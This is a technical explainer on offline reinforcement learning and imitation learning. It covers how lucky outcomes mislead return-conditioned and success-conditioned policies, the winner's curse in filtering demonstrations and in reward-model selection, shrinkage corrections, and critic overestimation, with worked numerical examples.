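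A critic can also correct return conditioning. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) changes the requested return slightly during training and compares the critic's estimates for the two resulting actions. If the higher request leads to an action with a lower estimated quality, the method penalizes the policy. In the courier example, this would discourage a policy from taking the motorway for a target of 60 and the shortcut for a target of 100. Yang and Zhang report better agreement between requested and actual returns on D4RL, but the benchmark's standard locomotion tasks are deterministic, so those results provide little evidence about how the method handles luck.

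These methods need no separate model of the environment, but they depend on the critic, which brings errors of its own.

### A maze with random teleporters

Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, test more demandingly how a critic handles luck. In one OGBench maze, two "black holes" send the agent to one of three exits at random, and an exit may lead to a dead end. A recorded run that happened to land near the goal makes the black hole look like a shortcut. The paper calls this a "path mirage".

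One of the methods it tests, HIQL, adapts IQL to reaching goals but takes the expectile over next states, as in the single loss. HIQL steered a simulated four-legged robot to the goal in 34 to 42 per cent of attempts in the teleporter maze, depending on the dataset. In a large maze without teleporters, it reached the goal in 91 per cent of attempts on the dataset of direct runs to goals. The mazes also differ in layout, so Bae and colleagues varied the number of black holes in the teleporter maze from zero to four. On direct runs, HIQL's success rate was high with no black holes and fell substantially as their number grew.

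Separate losses may not be enough here. *Efficient Hierarchical Implicit Flow Q-learning for Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports scores for two simpler methods on the dataset of direct runs. GCIVL, which trains only a state-value critic, scored 38.9, while GCIQL, which also estimates action quality, scored 32.8. The difference is within the noise, but in theory GCIQL should have scored higher. Other errors in its critic, or differences in how the two methods train their policies, may have outweighed the benefit.

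Bae and colleagues' own method plans routes around unreliable transitions:

1. A model predicts the next five steps from each recorded state and identifies the states where the future is most uncertain.
2. The program groups these states and chooses a landmark for each group.
3. For each possible move between landmarks, it checks all the places that recorded runs reached afterwards. A move gets an infinite cost if any of them has no route to the goal.
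4. It finds the cheapest route and directs the agent from one landmark to the next.

The method also trains the critic on short segments of runs, so that errors accumulate over shorter distances. The method succeeded in 90 to 93 per cent of attempts in the teleporter maze. When an ordinary distance estimate replaced the check on what happens after each move, average success on two of the datasets fell from 91 to 44 per cent.

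The cost rule is more cautious than averaging over chance outcomes. Taken literally, it would reject a route with a 1 per cent risk of a dead end even if every alternative were much slower. The method also adds a predictive model, a planning stage and several settings to tune. The published scores use the best settings that Bae and colleagues found.

### When apparent luck was knowledge

All these corrections assume that the records include whatever the demonstrator knew. Suppose traffic is light on 30 per cent of days, and the couriers hear a traffic report that the firm doesn't record. They take the shortcut only when traffic is light, so every shortcut in the firm's records earns 100 points. On other days they take the motorway and earn 60, so they average 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72 points.

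Averaging no longer helps, because the records contain no shortcut trips in heavy traffic. A critic trained on them assigns a value of 100 to the shortcut and 60 to the motorway, but a learner that always took the shortcut without access to the report would average 44. ESPER would not detect the problem either, because traffic is light on every recorded shortcut trip, so knowing that a trip belongs to a "shortcut" cluster adds no information about the next state once the action is known. DoC's guarantee does not apply, because it assumes that outcomes are as frequent in the data as in the environment.

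The data can mislead the learner even when only some of the demonstrators are informed. If half of the couriers hear the report and the rest choose at random, the shortcut's recorded average is 65 points, still above the motorway's 60.

Whether a return of 100 was lucky therefore depends on what information the learner will have. The correct score for a shortcut is 44 if the learner won't have the report. If it will, that score would discourage it from taking shortcuts even when the report favours them, and always taking the motorway earns only 60, compared with 72 for following the report. The simplest remedy is to record the report and include it in the state.

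If that is impossible, earlier events may reveal some of the missing information. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) distinguishes unrecorded facts that the expert can see from unrecorded disturbances that the expert can't see but that affect both the recorded states and actions. A traffic report is an example of the first, and a gust of wind that disturbs both a car's position and its steering could be an example of the second. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses the history of a run to infer some of what the expert saw. A courier's speed on the approach road might indicate how heavy the traffic is. But if the courier chooses a route before leaving the depot, there is no such history, and the firm can't recover the information from its delivery records alone.

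## When copying successes is guaranteed to help

Engineers can do without these corrections for luck when every run ends in success or failure and success is exactly what they want. In that case, copying the actions from successful runs cannot lower the success rate. Russo calls this method success conditioning and proves the result under a few assumptions.

### What the guarantee assumes

The label must be binary, and it must be the true objective, so that a higher success rate is all the designers are after.

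A single behaviour policy, π₀, must also have chosen every recorded action using only the recorded state. Couriers who act on an unrecorded traffic report break this premise. A dataset that mixes several demonstrators can break it too, because an expert who opens with a weak move often still succeeds through later moves. Russo handles mixtures by including the whole history of the run in the state, because that history contains clues about who is acting.

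Finally, the learned policy must match the action frequencies in the successful runs exactly. That takes unlimited data and a flexible enough model. π₀ must also have a nonzero chance of success from every state.

The learned policy is then the one that linear weights produce,

π₊(a|s) = π₀(a|s) × Q(s,a)/V(s),

where Q is now the action's probability of success and V its average over the recorded actions. The learner also copies a weak action's lucky successes, but these are only as frequent as its success probability, so the action still loses ground to better ones.

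If the agent uses π₊ for one decision and then returns to π₀, its chance of success cannot fall, because π₊ shifts probability from below-average actions to above-average ones. The same holds in every state, so switching each later decision to π₊ as well cannot lower the chance of success for the whole run.

### Action-influence

The size of the improvement depends on how much the choice of action matters. Russo measures this by *action-influence*:

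I(s) = (standard deviation of Q across the recorded actions / V(s))².

It is zero if π₀ always takes the same action, or if all its actions are equally likely to succeed. At every state,

relative improvement = χ²(π₊‖π₀) = I(s).

The relative improvement is the gain in success probability from using π₊ for one decision, divided by V. The middle term is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average over π₀ of the squared relative change in each action's probability. Here the relative change is Q/V − 1, so the average is the action-influence, I(s). The gain from one decision is the variance of Q divided by V, as Štrupl and colleagues found for linear weights, and dividing by V again also gives I(s). Over a whole run the relative improvement is at least I(s), since later decisions improve too.

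Russo's simplest example has two options, which succeed with probability 0.495 and 0.505. The recorded policy picks each half the time and succeeds at a rate of 0.5. Among its successes, 49.5 per cent come from the first option and 50.5 per cent from the second, so the new success rate is

0.495 × 0.495 + 0.505 × 0.505 = 0.50005.

Action-influence is 0.0001, so the gain is 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005. Always choosing the better option would have gained 0.005, a hundred times as much. Copying successes helps much more when the options differ more. In the simplest test in Dichotomy of Control, action-influence is 1.78, which matches the rise in the success rate from 0.18 to 0.5.

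Even then, the change in the policy is limited. Q is at most 1, so no action's probability can grow by a factor of more than 1/V. If π₀ succeeds half the time, an action it takes once in a thousand decisions can rise to at most twice in a thousand, however good it is. Russo proves that π₊ is, to a first approximation, the best policy among all those no further from π₀ than π₊ is, as measured by chi-squared divergence averaged over the states in successful runs.

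The identity also gives engineers a check that requires no new runs, because they can compute the divergence from the two policies alone, at states from recorded successes. If the policy has hardly changed, the successes offered little to learn from. A large change is harder to interpret, because fitting errors and faulty labels also change a policy. Russo leaves open how well the check works in realistic training.

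Repeating the procedure, with fresh runs from each new policy, compounds the gains. But with the two nearly equal options, it would take about 110 rounds to choose the better one 90 per cent of the time. In *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) make a larger change to the policy from a single dataset. They train one network to act both with and without conditioning on a good outcome, then exaggerate the difference between the two when the policy runs. In theory, this gives a policy proportional to π₀ × (Q/V)^w, where the engineer chooses w and w = 1 is ordinary success conditioning.

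Frans and colleagues also prove that weighting actions by any non-negative, increasing function of their *true* advantage never makes the policy worse. The guarantee does not extend to observed returns, which include luck. In their tests on simulated tasks with goals, raising w from 1 to 3 increased success at moving a cube using camera images from 13 to 37 per cent. In the mazes with random teleporters, success rose from 24 to 35 per cent for a four-legged robot. It fell from 46 to 41 per cent for a simple moving point, but chance could explain that difference.

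### How a threshold changes the objective

Many tasks have graded returns, so engineers must decide what counts as success. Russo describes a method that rescales the return to lie between 0 and 1, then labels each run a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. A run with a rescaled return of 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of being labeled a success. The average label equals the average rescaled return, so the guarantee still holds.

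People usually call a run successful if its return exceeds a threshold. This breaks the first premise, because the learner now improves its chance of exceeding the threshold, which is only a *proxy reward* for the average return. (Labels can be poor proxies for other reasons, such as a faulty success detector.) As with the couriers, luck can let a worse action do better on the proxy.

Russo gives an exact formula for the effect on a single decision:

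gain with the proxy / gain with faithful labels = √(Ĩ/I) × correlation(A, Ã).

Here I and A are the action-influence and advantages for the true return, and Ĩ and Ã are the same quantities for the proxy. The square root measures how much more sharply the proxy separates the actions than the true return does. The correlation measures whether the proxy ranks the actions correctly, and the policy gets worse if the correlation is negative. With two actions the correlation is always +1 or −1, which is why one threshold gave the couriers the best policy in the table and another gave them the worst.

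The formula explains Russo's earlier example of one good, reliable option among 99 volatile ones. The good option's payoffs follow a Beta(18, 2) distribution. Each volatile option's payoffs follow a Beta distribution whose two parameters are equal and drawn at random between 0.3 and 0.7. Averaging over those parameters gives the following results.

| Success label | √(Ĩ/I) | Correlation | Share choosing the good option | Average payoff |
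|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain cloning) | – | – | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Faithful | 1 | 1 | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Payoff above 0.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Payoff above 0.99 | 5.7 | −0.2 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.8 ranks the options slightly less accurately but separates them much more sharply, so it gains about 2.6 times as much as faithful labels. A threshold of 0.99 separates them even more sharply, but mostly by volatility, and it loses about as much as faithful labels gain. None of the policies comes close to the 0.9 earned by always choosing the good option, because that option is rare in the data they start from.

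### States that successful runs rarely visit

Luck causes a different problem when the fit is not exact. Successful runs result from luck as well as good actions, and the learned policy will reach states that the lucky runs avoided.

Suppose a robot slides into a ditch in 20 per cent of runs whatever it does. From the ditch, the recorded policy gets out and finishes the task 1 per cent of the time, while its overall success rate is 50 per cent. A state's share of successful runs is its share of all runs multiplied by V(s), here 1 per cent, and divided by the overall success rate, so the ditch appears in only 0.4 per cent of successful runs. The learned policy will still end up in the ditch in 20 per cent of its runs, but it will have been trained on very few examples of how to get out.

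Russo bounds the resulting error. If the trained policy's average loss per successful run exceeds the minimum by Δ, its success rate differs from that of π₊ by at most

√(MΔ/2).

M is the largest ratio of how often π₊ visits a state to how often the successful recorded runs visited it. (The paper's main text inverts this ratio, but the proof uses the version given here.) In the robot example, M is at least 50. With Δ = 0.001, the bound is about 2 percentage points if M = 1 and about 16 if M = 50. This is a worst-case bound, so the actual error may be much smaller.

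If actions have fully predictable effects, M equals 1, because copying the successful actions also reproduces the states they led to. Russo points out that this case includes text generation, where the model adds each chosen word to the text so far.

### Pooling demonstrations made for different goals

A common way to train one policy to reach many goals is to pool recordings of attempts at all of them and label each action with the outcome that followed, whatever the demonstrator intended. The policy then learns to predict the action from the state and the outcome. For example, an attempt to put a cup on the shelf that ends with the cup on the table becomes a demonstration of putting a cup on the table.

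Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, show that this can produce a policy worse than the ones that supplied the data. They split the method into two steps:

1. *Averaging.* Pooling replaces the separate policies for each goal with their average in each state, weighted by how often each goal was being pursued there.
2. *Reweighting.* Conditioning on an outcome multiplies each action's probability in this average policy by its chance of leading to that outcome.

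Reweighting never does harm, but averaging can lose more than reweighting recovers. In one example with one state and two equally common goals, the final policies earn about 13 per cent less reward than the original ones.

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022), in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, give a case that is easy to work by hand. There are two goals, which the agent has to pursue equally often. Each has a matching action that reaches it with probability α and otherwise leads to the other goal. Take α = 0.6. The best policy always uses the matching action and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. In the pooled recordings of this policy, both actions are equally common. Among the runs that ended at the first goal, 60 per cent used the matching action, and the other 40 per cent were failed attempts at the second goal. A policy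 trained on the relabelled runs copies these proportions and succeeds with probability

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

More data would not change this figure, and further rounds of collecting and relabelling leave it where it is.

The result is consistent with Russo's theorem, which compares the learned policy with the average policy of the pooled data. That average policy does not depend on the goal, takes each action half the time and succeeds 50 per cent of the time, so relabelling improves on it. The drop from 60 to 52 per cent is relative to a policy that used the goal, and pooling had already discarded that information. Eysenbach and colleagues likewise prove that the relabelled policy is at least as good as the average one, but they call this an "apples-to-oranges comparison".

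The damage depends on the goals and on how random the environment is. According to Eysenbach and colleagues, averaging has no effect if different goals take the agent through different states, and it can help if they call for similar actions, because each goal has more data. It does harm when goals require different actions in the same states. That harm is smaller in predictable environments, where an action's outcome identifies the goals it is good for. If α were 0.99 in the two-goal example, success would fall only from 99 to 98 per cent. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025), Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues prove more generally that relabelling gives nearly optimal policies when a finite environment is close enough to deterministic.

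One way to avoid the loss is to keep only the runs that reached the goal the agent was pursuing. The 2025 analysis shows that the method is then equivalent to weighting linearly by return, which converges to the best policy over repeated rounds. Filtering leaves less data to learn from, however, and discards 40 per cent of the runs in the two-goal example.

Eysenbach and colleagues instead keep the relabelled runs and correct for the averaging. They train a second policy to copy the pooled actions without seeing the outcome, then divide the first policy's probabilities by the second's. The ratio measures how much each action raises the chance of the outcome, and they use it to reweight the original policy for that goal. On an existing set of goal-reaching tasks, the median improvement from this correction was only 3 per cent. They then made the data less balanced. The median improvement was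 149 per cent when 95 per cent of the recorded actions were deliberately suboptimal, and 62 per cent when the goals came from a narrower range. They suggest that the original tasks may have been accidentally easy for relabelling because their data were close to uniform.

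## The winner's curse in top-percentile filtering

Teams can apply a top-percentile filter to whole recordings or to the people who made them. A recording is more likely to pass such a filter if the error in its score is positive, so the scores of the recordings that pass are too high on average. This bias, called the *winner's curse*, often leaves the ranking sound, but if some demonstrators' scores are noisier than others', a strict filter can select mostly the worse demonstrators.

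### How much of a high score is quality

Suppose many operators each record one run of the same task. An operator's quality is here the score they would average over many runs, and the error in a single run's score averages zero and is unrelated to quality. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality:

reliability = Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

The best straight-line prediction of quality from the score has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the scores. The error is independent of quality, so the covariance is just Var(quality), and the slope is the reliability. If quality and error are both Gaussian, the average quality at every score lies exactly on this line:

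expected quality given the score = mean + reliability × (score − mean).

If quality has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 3, the reliability is 1/4 and the scores have a standard deviation of 2. The top 10 per cent of a Gaussian distribution average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the top 10 per cent of operators score about 3.5 points above the mean on average. Their quality averages only 0.88 points above the mean, a quarter as much. The top 1 per cent score 5.3 points above the mean on average, and their quality averages 1.33 points above it.

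Going from the top 10 to the top 1 per cent increases the gain in quality by about half and discards nine tenths of the remaining data. Better scores would help more, since the gain at a fixed percentile is proportional to the square root of the scores' reliability. Perfect scores would double it, to 1.76 for the top 10 per cent.

Reliability depends on how much the operators differ as well as on the scoring error. If the operators were more alike, with a quality variance of 0.25, reliability would fall from 0.25 to 0.08 with the same error. *Reliability and statistical power* describes a similar situation in psychology, where an effect can be robust and still be an unreliable measure of how people differ.

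The slope of the line is positive whenever operators differ at all. If the error is independent, Gaussian and equally large for everyone, a stricter filter therefore always selects better operators on average. The improvement is smaller than the difference in scores, and the only disadvantage of the stricter filter is that it leaves less data.

The same error affects exponential weighting differently. Gaussian error with the same variance for every recording multiplies each expected weight by the same factor. With unlimited data this factor cancels, so the weighted average quality is the same as with perfect scores. However, a few lucky recordings get most of the weight. A standard measure of the effective share of the data is exp(−Var(score)/T²), where T is the temperature. In the example, the error reduces this share from 78 to 37 per cent at T = 2, and from 37 to 2 per cent at T = 1.

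### The optimizer's curse

The same effect occurs whenever someone picks the highest of several estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006) called it the "optimizer's curse". They simulated a choice among three equally good options whose estimated values had errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate was too high by 0.85 on average. With 30 such options, it would be too high by about 2.

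*Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the original paper's figures for unequal options, which were too low. When neighbouring options differ by 1, the analyst picks the best one 73 per cent of the time, but the winning estimate is still too high by 0.54, rather than the 0.22 first published. A large overestimate therefore does not prove that a filter chose badly.

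### The same formula for reward models

Developers of language models often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then select answers by its score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, apply the regression formula to this case. With X for the true reward and Z for independent noise, the expected true reward of an answer with a score of x is

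E[X] + (x − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

This is the formula above, except that the noise may have a nonzero mean. It is exact if both variables are Gaussian, and approximately right if X is Gaussian and the noise stays within a small range. Selecting for a high score then raises both the true reward and the noise, in proportion to their variances. Gao and colleagues call this "regressional Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

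To test how selection behaves in practice, Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels. They then generated up to 60,000 answers to a question and kept the one that a smaller model scored highest. This procedure, called "best-of-n", is a very strict top-percentile filter. As the number of answers grew, the true reward of the chosen answer rose at first and later fell. Under the formula's assumptions it could only have risen, so they conclude that there was another source of error. They mainly suspect that the small models scored unfamiliar answers inaccurately.

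Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether a reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it puts two answers in the right order, reveals how much selection will disappoint. Under Gaussian assumptions it should, because accuracy then depends only on reliability. They solved the relation numerically, but it also has a simple form:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√reliability)/π.

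The operators' reliability of 1/4 corresponds to an accuracy of two thirds, and an accuracy of 75 per cent to a reliability of 1/2.

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on preference data with different fractions of the labels reversed, then used each model in turn as the truth for the other nine. Some pairs followed the predicted relation, but others deviated far from it. Stricter selection hardly ever lowered the true reward when one model served as the truth, but with another it did so for nearly all the remaining models, although the accuracies were similar. An engineer therefore can't tell from average accuracy whether a strict filter is safe.

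### Careful and reckless demonstrators

One way to break the formula needs no exotic errors at all. Keep the Gaussian noise, but let its size differ between demonstrators.

Suppose half of the demonstrators are careful, with a quality of 1 and an error standard deviation of 0.5. The other half are reckless, with a quality of 0 and an error standard deviation of 2. The filter keeps every recording that scores above a cutoff.

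| Cut | Share of data kept | Average score of kept data | Share from careful demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 65% | 1.4 | 68% |
| 1 | 40% | 1.7 | 62% |
| 1.33 | 25% | 2.1 | 50% |
| 2 | 9% | 2.9 | 13% |
| 3 | 3% | 3.9 | under 0.1% |

The last column is also the average quality of the kept data, since quality is either 1 or 0. A cutoff of 3 is four standard deviations above the mean for careful demonstrators but only one and a half above the mean for reckless ones, so more than 99.9 per cent of the recordings that pass are reckless. Filtering is better than using all the data only if it keeps more than about a quarter of the recordings.

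Reliability over the whole dataset is about 0.11, which is low but positive, so it doesn't reveal the problem. With that value, the regression formula would predict an average quality of 0.86 above a cut of 3, but the true average is almost zero.

The couriers' two routes were an example of this. Unequal noise can also come from how a team keeps records. Suppose operators all come from the population in the first example, but half have a single run on file and half have an average over 12 runs. The error variance is 3 for the first half and 0.25 for the second. More than 99 per cent of the operators who score above 4 have a single run on file.

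### Selection in self-improvement loops

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, directly measured the winner's curse in language models that revise their own instructions. Their experiments select instructions rather than demonstrations, but the selection step is the same. In each round, Qwen models wrote four new versions of their current instruction. A program scored each version on a small set of questions and adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction. Another 600 questions, not used for selection, gave an estimate of true accuracy.

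Hu and Tang measured how far the best of the four versions scored above the group's average, both on the questions used to select it and on other questions. The lead on the other questions divided by the lead on the selection questions is the reliability of the comparison. With 16 selection questions, reliability ranged from 0.01 to 0.51 across nine combinations of model, task and software. The Gaussian formula predicted it with an average error of 0.064 over selection sets of 8 to 256 questions. The formula overestimated reliability where a few rewrites were catastrophically bad, because the true effects were then far from Gaussian.

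They then ran a pre-registered study on three tasks: sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' queries (Banking77) and school mathematics (GSM8K). When the loops reused the same 16 questions throughout, the final instruction's score exceeded its true accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points.

The effect on the instructions themselves was less consistent. On TREC, going from 16 to 256 questions raised the true gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for a small model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for a larger one, but on GSM8K it made no clear difference. A badly inflated score did not always mean the loop had chosen much worse instructions.

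A loop can also lower quality, even with equal Gaussian noise. The guarantee for Gaussian noise only compares the selected items with the average of their pool, so the highest-scoring of four rewrites is on average at least as good as a random one of the four, but it can be worse than the instruction it replaces. After the first round, only 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites were improvements. If a rewrite is worse than the current instruction by one standard deviation of the measurement error, it still scores higher 16 per cent of the time, and when it does, the measured gain averages about half a standard deviation. A team that replaces its policy whenever a new one does better in a few test runs faces the same risk.

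### Shrinking the scores

If an engineer knows the reliability, the simplest correction is to replace each score with the quality the regression formula predicts. Statisticians call this *shrinkage* because it pulls scores towards the mean. In the operator example, it reduces the top 10 per cent's average from 3.5 to 0.88, which is their true average quality.

When all scores are equally noisy, shrinkage does not change which operators are in the top 10 per cent. Every score shrinks by the same factor, so the order stays the same and the learner copies the same recordings. With exponential weights, shrinkage is equivalent to dividing the temperature by the reliability.

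Shrinkage is much more useful when noise is unequal, because each score is then shrunk according to its own reliability. Among the careful and reckless demonstrators, quality has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. The reliability is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5 for a careful demonstrator's score and 0.25/(0.25 + 4) ≈ 0.06 for a reckless one's. A careful demonstrator's score of 1 shrinks to 0.75, while a reckless demonstrator's score of 3 shrinks to 0.65. A reckless demonstrator would need a score of 4.75 to reach 0.75.

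A filter that keeps all shrunken scores above 0.75 keeps about 25 per cent of the data, and 98 per cent of that comes from careful demonstrators. A filter of the same size on the original scores manages 50 per cent. The correction uses only the size of each demonstrator's error, with no information about who is better. (Quality takes only two values here, so the formula gives the best linear estimate and not the exact average.)

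Companies that test website changes on random groups of users have a similar problem, because they launch the changes with the highest measured benefit. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proposes a correction that shrinks each estimate by an amount that depends on the experiment's characteristics.

Errors that all candidates share are harder to remove. If one lenient rater grades every recording, all the scores are too high, but the differences between them look normal. Shrinking the scores towards the group's mean cannot correct an error in the mean itself. Hu and Tang had this problem because every rewrite in a round was tested on the same questions and compared with the same current instruction. Across 151 loops with 16 questions, shrinking each measured gain removed most of the overstatement on average, but in particular settings the corrected figures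 were still off by up to 8.5 points.

### Scoring again with fresh data

A team that doesn't know the reliability can measure again. Suppose each operator in the top 10 per cent records one more run, and the team uses only the new scores. The new errors are independent of the selection, so they average zero, and the new scores average 0.88 above the original mean. Splitting a dataset into one part for selection and another for evaluation works the same way.

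This corrects the estimate but doesn't change which operators were selected, so a policy trained on their demonstrations is no better. To choose better operators, the team would have to include the new scores in the ranking. If everyone recorded a second run and the team ranked people by their two-run averages, the reliability would rise from 0.25 to 0.4 and the quality of the top 10 per cent from 0.88 to 1.11. But their average score would be 2.8 above the mean, which is again too high, so the team would need a third run to get an unbiased estimate.

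Hu and Tang's results fit this distinction. Scoring the first and current instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in a loop's reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. This check used about a tenth of the resources of the loop's own evaluations. The remaining error is still as large as a typical gain, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

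Using fresh data inside the loop did not help. One rule chose the best rewrite on half of the selection questions and adopted it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 questions in total, the final instructions were 1.6 points worse than under the simple rule, with a standard error of 1.2. Splitting the 16 questions leaves only eight for choosing the rewrite, and the second test can reject real improvements. In a smaller trial with three runs, drawing new questions every round did not raise the final gain either.

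### Several runs per demonstrator

Collecting more runs from each demonstrator improves both the estimate and the selection. An average over m runs has 1/m of the error variance of a single run, so four runs raise the operators' reliability from 0.25 to 0.57. The top 10 per cent are then 1.33 better than average, the same as the top 1 per cent selected on single runs.

Recording each operator several times can be a good use of a fixed budget. With 1,000 runs, a team could record 1,000 operators once each and keep the top 1 per cent, which leaves 10 runs to train on. It could instead record 250 operators four times each and keep the top 10 per cent, which leaves 100 runs of about the same average quality.

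With more runs per demonstrator, the careful-and-reckless reversal still occurs, but only with stricter filters. With one run each, the filter does worse than no filter if it keeps less than 25 per cent of the data. This threshold falls to 9 per cent with four runs and 0.4 per cent with 16. Repeated runs also show how much each demonstrator's scores vary, which is necessary for shrinkage.

All this depends on the errors being new each time. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, ask which firms an observer should imitate to learn good practice. In their simulation, 50 firms have either high or low skill, and new entrants replace the worst-performing 10 per cent in each period. If luck is drawn anew every period, each period is a separate test of skill, and the share of high-skill firms keeps rising, whether luck follows a Gaussian distribution or one with far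 more extreme values.

If a firm's luck never changes after the first draw, surviving 100 periods shows only that the draw was good enough. Under Gaussian luck, the share of skilled firms still rises with age. Under the more extreme distribution, it rises at first and then falls back towards a half, so the oldest firms are worse examples to imitate than younger ones.

A demonstrator's scores can also contain lasting errors, for example if the same lenient rater always grades them or they always get the easier version of a task. Suppose lasting errors account for 1 unit of the operators' error variance of 3. However many runs they record, the reliability cannot rise above 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The usual check is the correlation between two runs by the same operators, which equals the reliability of a single run when errors are independent. Here it would overstate that reliability as 0.5 instead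 of 0.25, because the lasting error repeats across runs, as quality does.

### Fresh data that repeat the error

Re-scoring also fails when the score comes from a predictive model whose mistakes recur. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) identified 55 papers in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that fitted a model to data, used it to optimise a decision and reported an improvement. Of these, 53 used a predictive model to estimate the outcomes of untried decisions, and in 35 of those it was the same model used to choose the decisions.

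Bastani and colleagues simulated the placement of refugees in 43 American locations. They based the simulation on a real programme but designed it so that no reassignment could change the expected employment rate. They trained three kinds of model on 33,000 simulated refugees, then used each model both to place another 1,000 and to predict the result. The models predicted gains of around 60 per cent, although the true gain was zero. Published studies of real refugee placement had reported gains of 22 to 75 per cent.

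The simulation shows that the method would have indicated gains whether or not they were real. It does not show that the published gains were false, and one of the original research teams has since found gains with a method that does not rely on a model's predictions.

A common defence is to evaluate the decisions with a second model, trained on separate data. This works if each model's errors are random. Bastani and colleagues give a simple example of errors that are not random. The benefit of a treatment rises in proportion to the dose up to 99 per cent of the maximum dose, then drops steeply to zero at the maximum. A straight line fits these data almost perfectly, with a typical error of about 6 per cent of the largest benefit. Choosing the dose with the highest predicted benefit means choosing the maximum dose, where the line predicts 99.5 per cent of the largest benefit but the actual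 benefit is zero. A second line, fitted to new patients, would be the same and would give the same wrong prediction.

More flexible models can have the same fault because they also smooth over regions with little data. In the refugee simulation, the researchers retrained the models on resampled versions of the training data and repeated the evaluation. The false gain was at least as large as before for one kind of model and smaller but still large for another. It almost disappeared for the third, but that kind produced sizeable errors in other versions of the simulation.

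The alternative is to use only observed outcomes. If refugees were placed at random with known probabilities, an analyst can take those who happened to be sent to the recommended location and weight each one's outcome by the inverse of the probability of that placement. This estimate is unbiased, but with 43 locations few refugees match, and in the simulation it varied too much to be useful.

Engineers who score demonstrations with a critic can check its scores by training a second critic on a separate part of the demonstrations. But if both critics overrate the same rare actions, their agreement is not evidence that the actions are good.

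## How a critic comes to overvalue actions

A critic can overrate an action even if its training averages out every lucky outcome. Most critics learn partly from their own estimates, so an error in one estimate becomes part of the training target for another.

### Estimates as training targets

The simplest critic fits the observed return that followed each recorded action. Bootstrapping replaces most of that return with a prediction. For a recorded step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the critic moves its estimate Q̂(s,a) towards

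target = r + γQ̂(s′,a′),

where γ is the discount factor and a′ is an action in the next state. After many passes over the data, news of a reward has travelled back to the decisions that led to it. Errors travel the same way. With γ = 0.99, an estimate that is 10 points too high adds about 6 points to the estimate for an action that leads there 50 steps earlier.

Engineers accept this because bootstrapped estimates vary less than single returns and can combine good parts of different runs. Nair and colleagues compared methods on a simulated running task where all of them could also collect new data. AWR and MARWIL, which rely on observed returns, learned about ten times more slowly than methods with bootstrapped critics.

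If the designer sets a′ to the next action in the recording, as SARSA does, the critic estimates the quality of actions under π₀. To estimate the value of a better policy, the designer can instead sample a′ from the policy in training or take the action with the highest estimate, as Q-learning does.

### The highest of several noisy estimates

Suppose two actions in s′ are both worth 50 points, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 10 points too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. The higher estimate is 60 in three cases out of four, so it averages

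0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55.

Each estimate is right on average, but a target that uses the maximum is 5 points too high. This is the winner's curse again, but now the inflated number is used to train other estimates. If every earlier state offers a similar choice with fresh errors, the excess at each state is 5 points plus the discounted excess from the next state. With γ = 0.9, the excess grows from 5 points to 9.5 one step back, and approaches 50 over many steps. Averaging over a policy's actions instead of taking the maximum doesn't fully avoid the problem, because a policy trained to favour high estimates also favours overestimates.

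*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes a further source of error in networks that have a separate output for each action. These networks give the same action similar values in different states. A reward for an action in one state can therefore raise that action's estimated value in another state above the estimates for the alternatives, and the maximum then selects it.

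### Actions that nobody recorded

The critic gets feedback only on recorded actions. If it stored its estimates in a table, an action missing from the data would keep its random initial value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the maximum over actions could still select that action. A neural network instead extrapolates to missing actions, but the data can't correct its estimates for them when they are wrong.

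Suppose no courier has ever taken the ferry, but the critic happens to value it at 90 points. Taking the maximum over all routes then values the start of a delivery at 90 points instead of 60, so any earlier decision that leads to a delivery looks 30 points too good. More records of the motorway and the shortcut may not correct this error. An agent that could collect its own data would try the ferry and learn how good it is.

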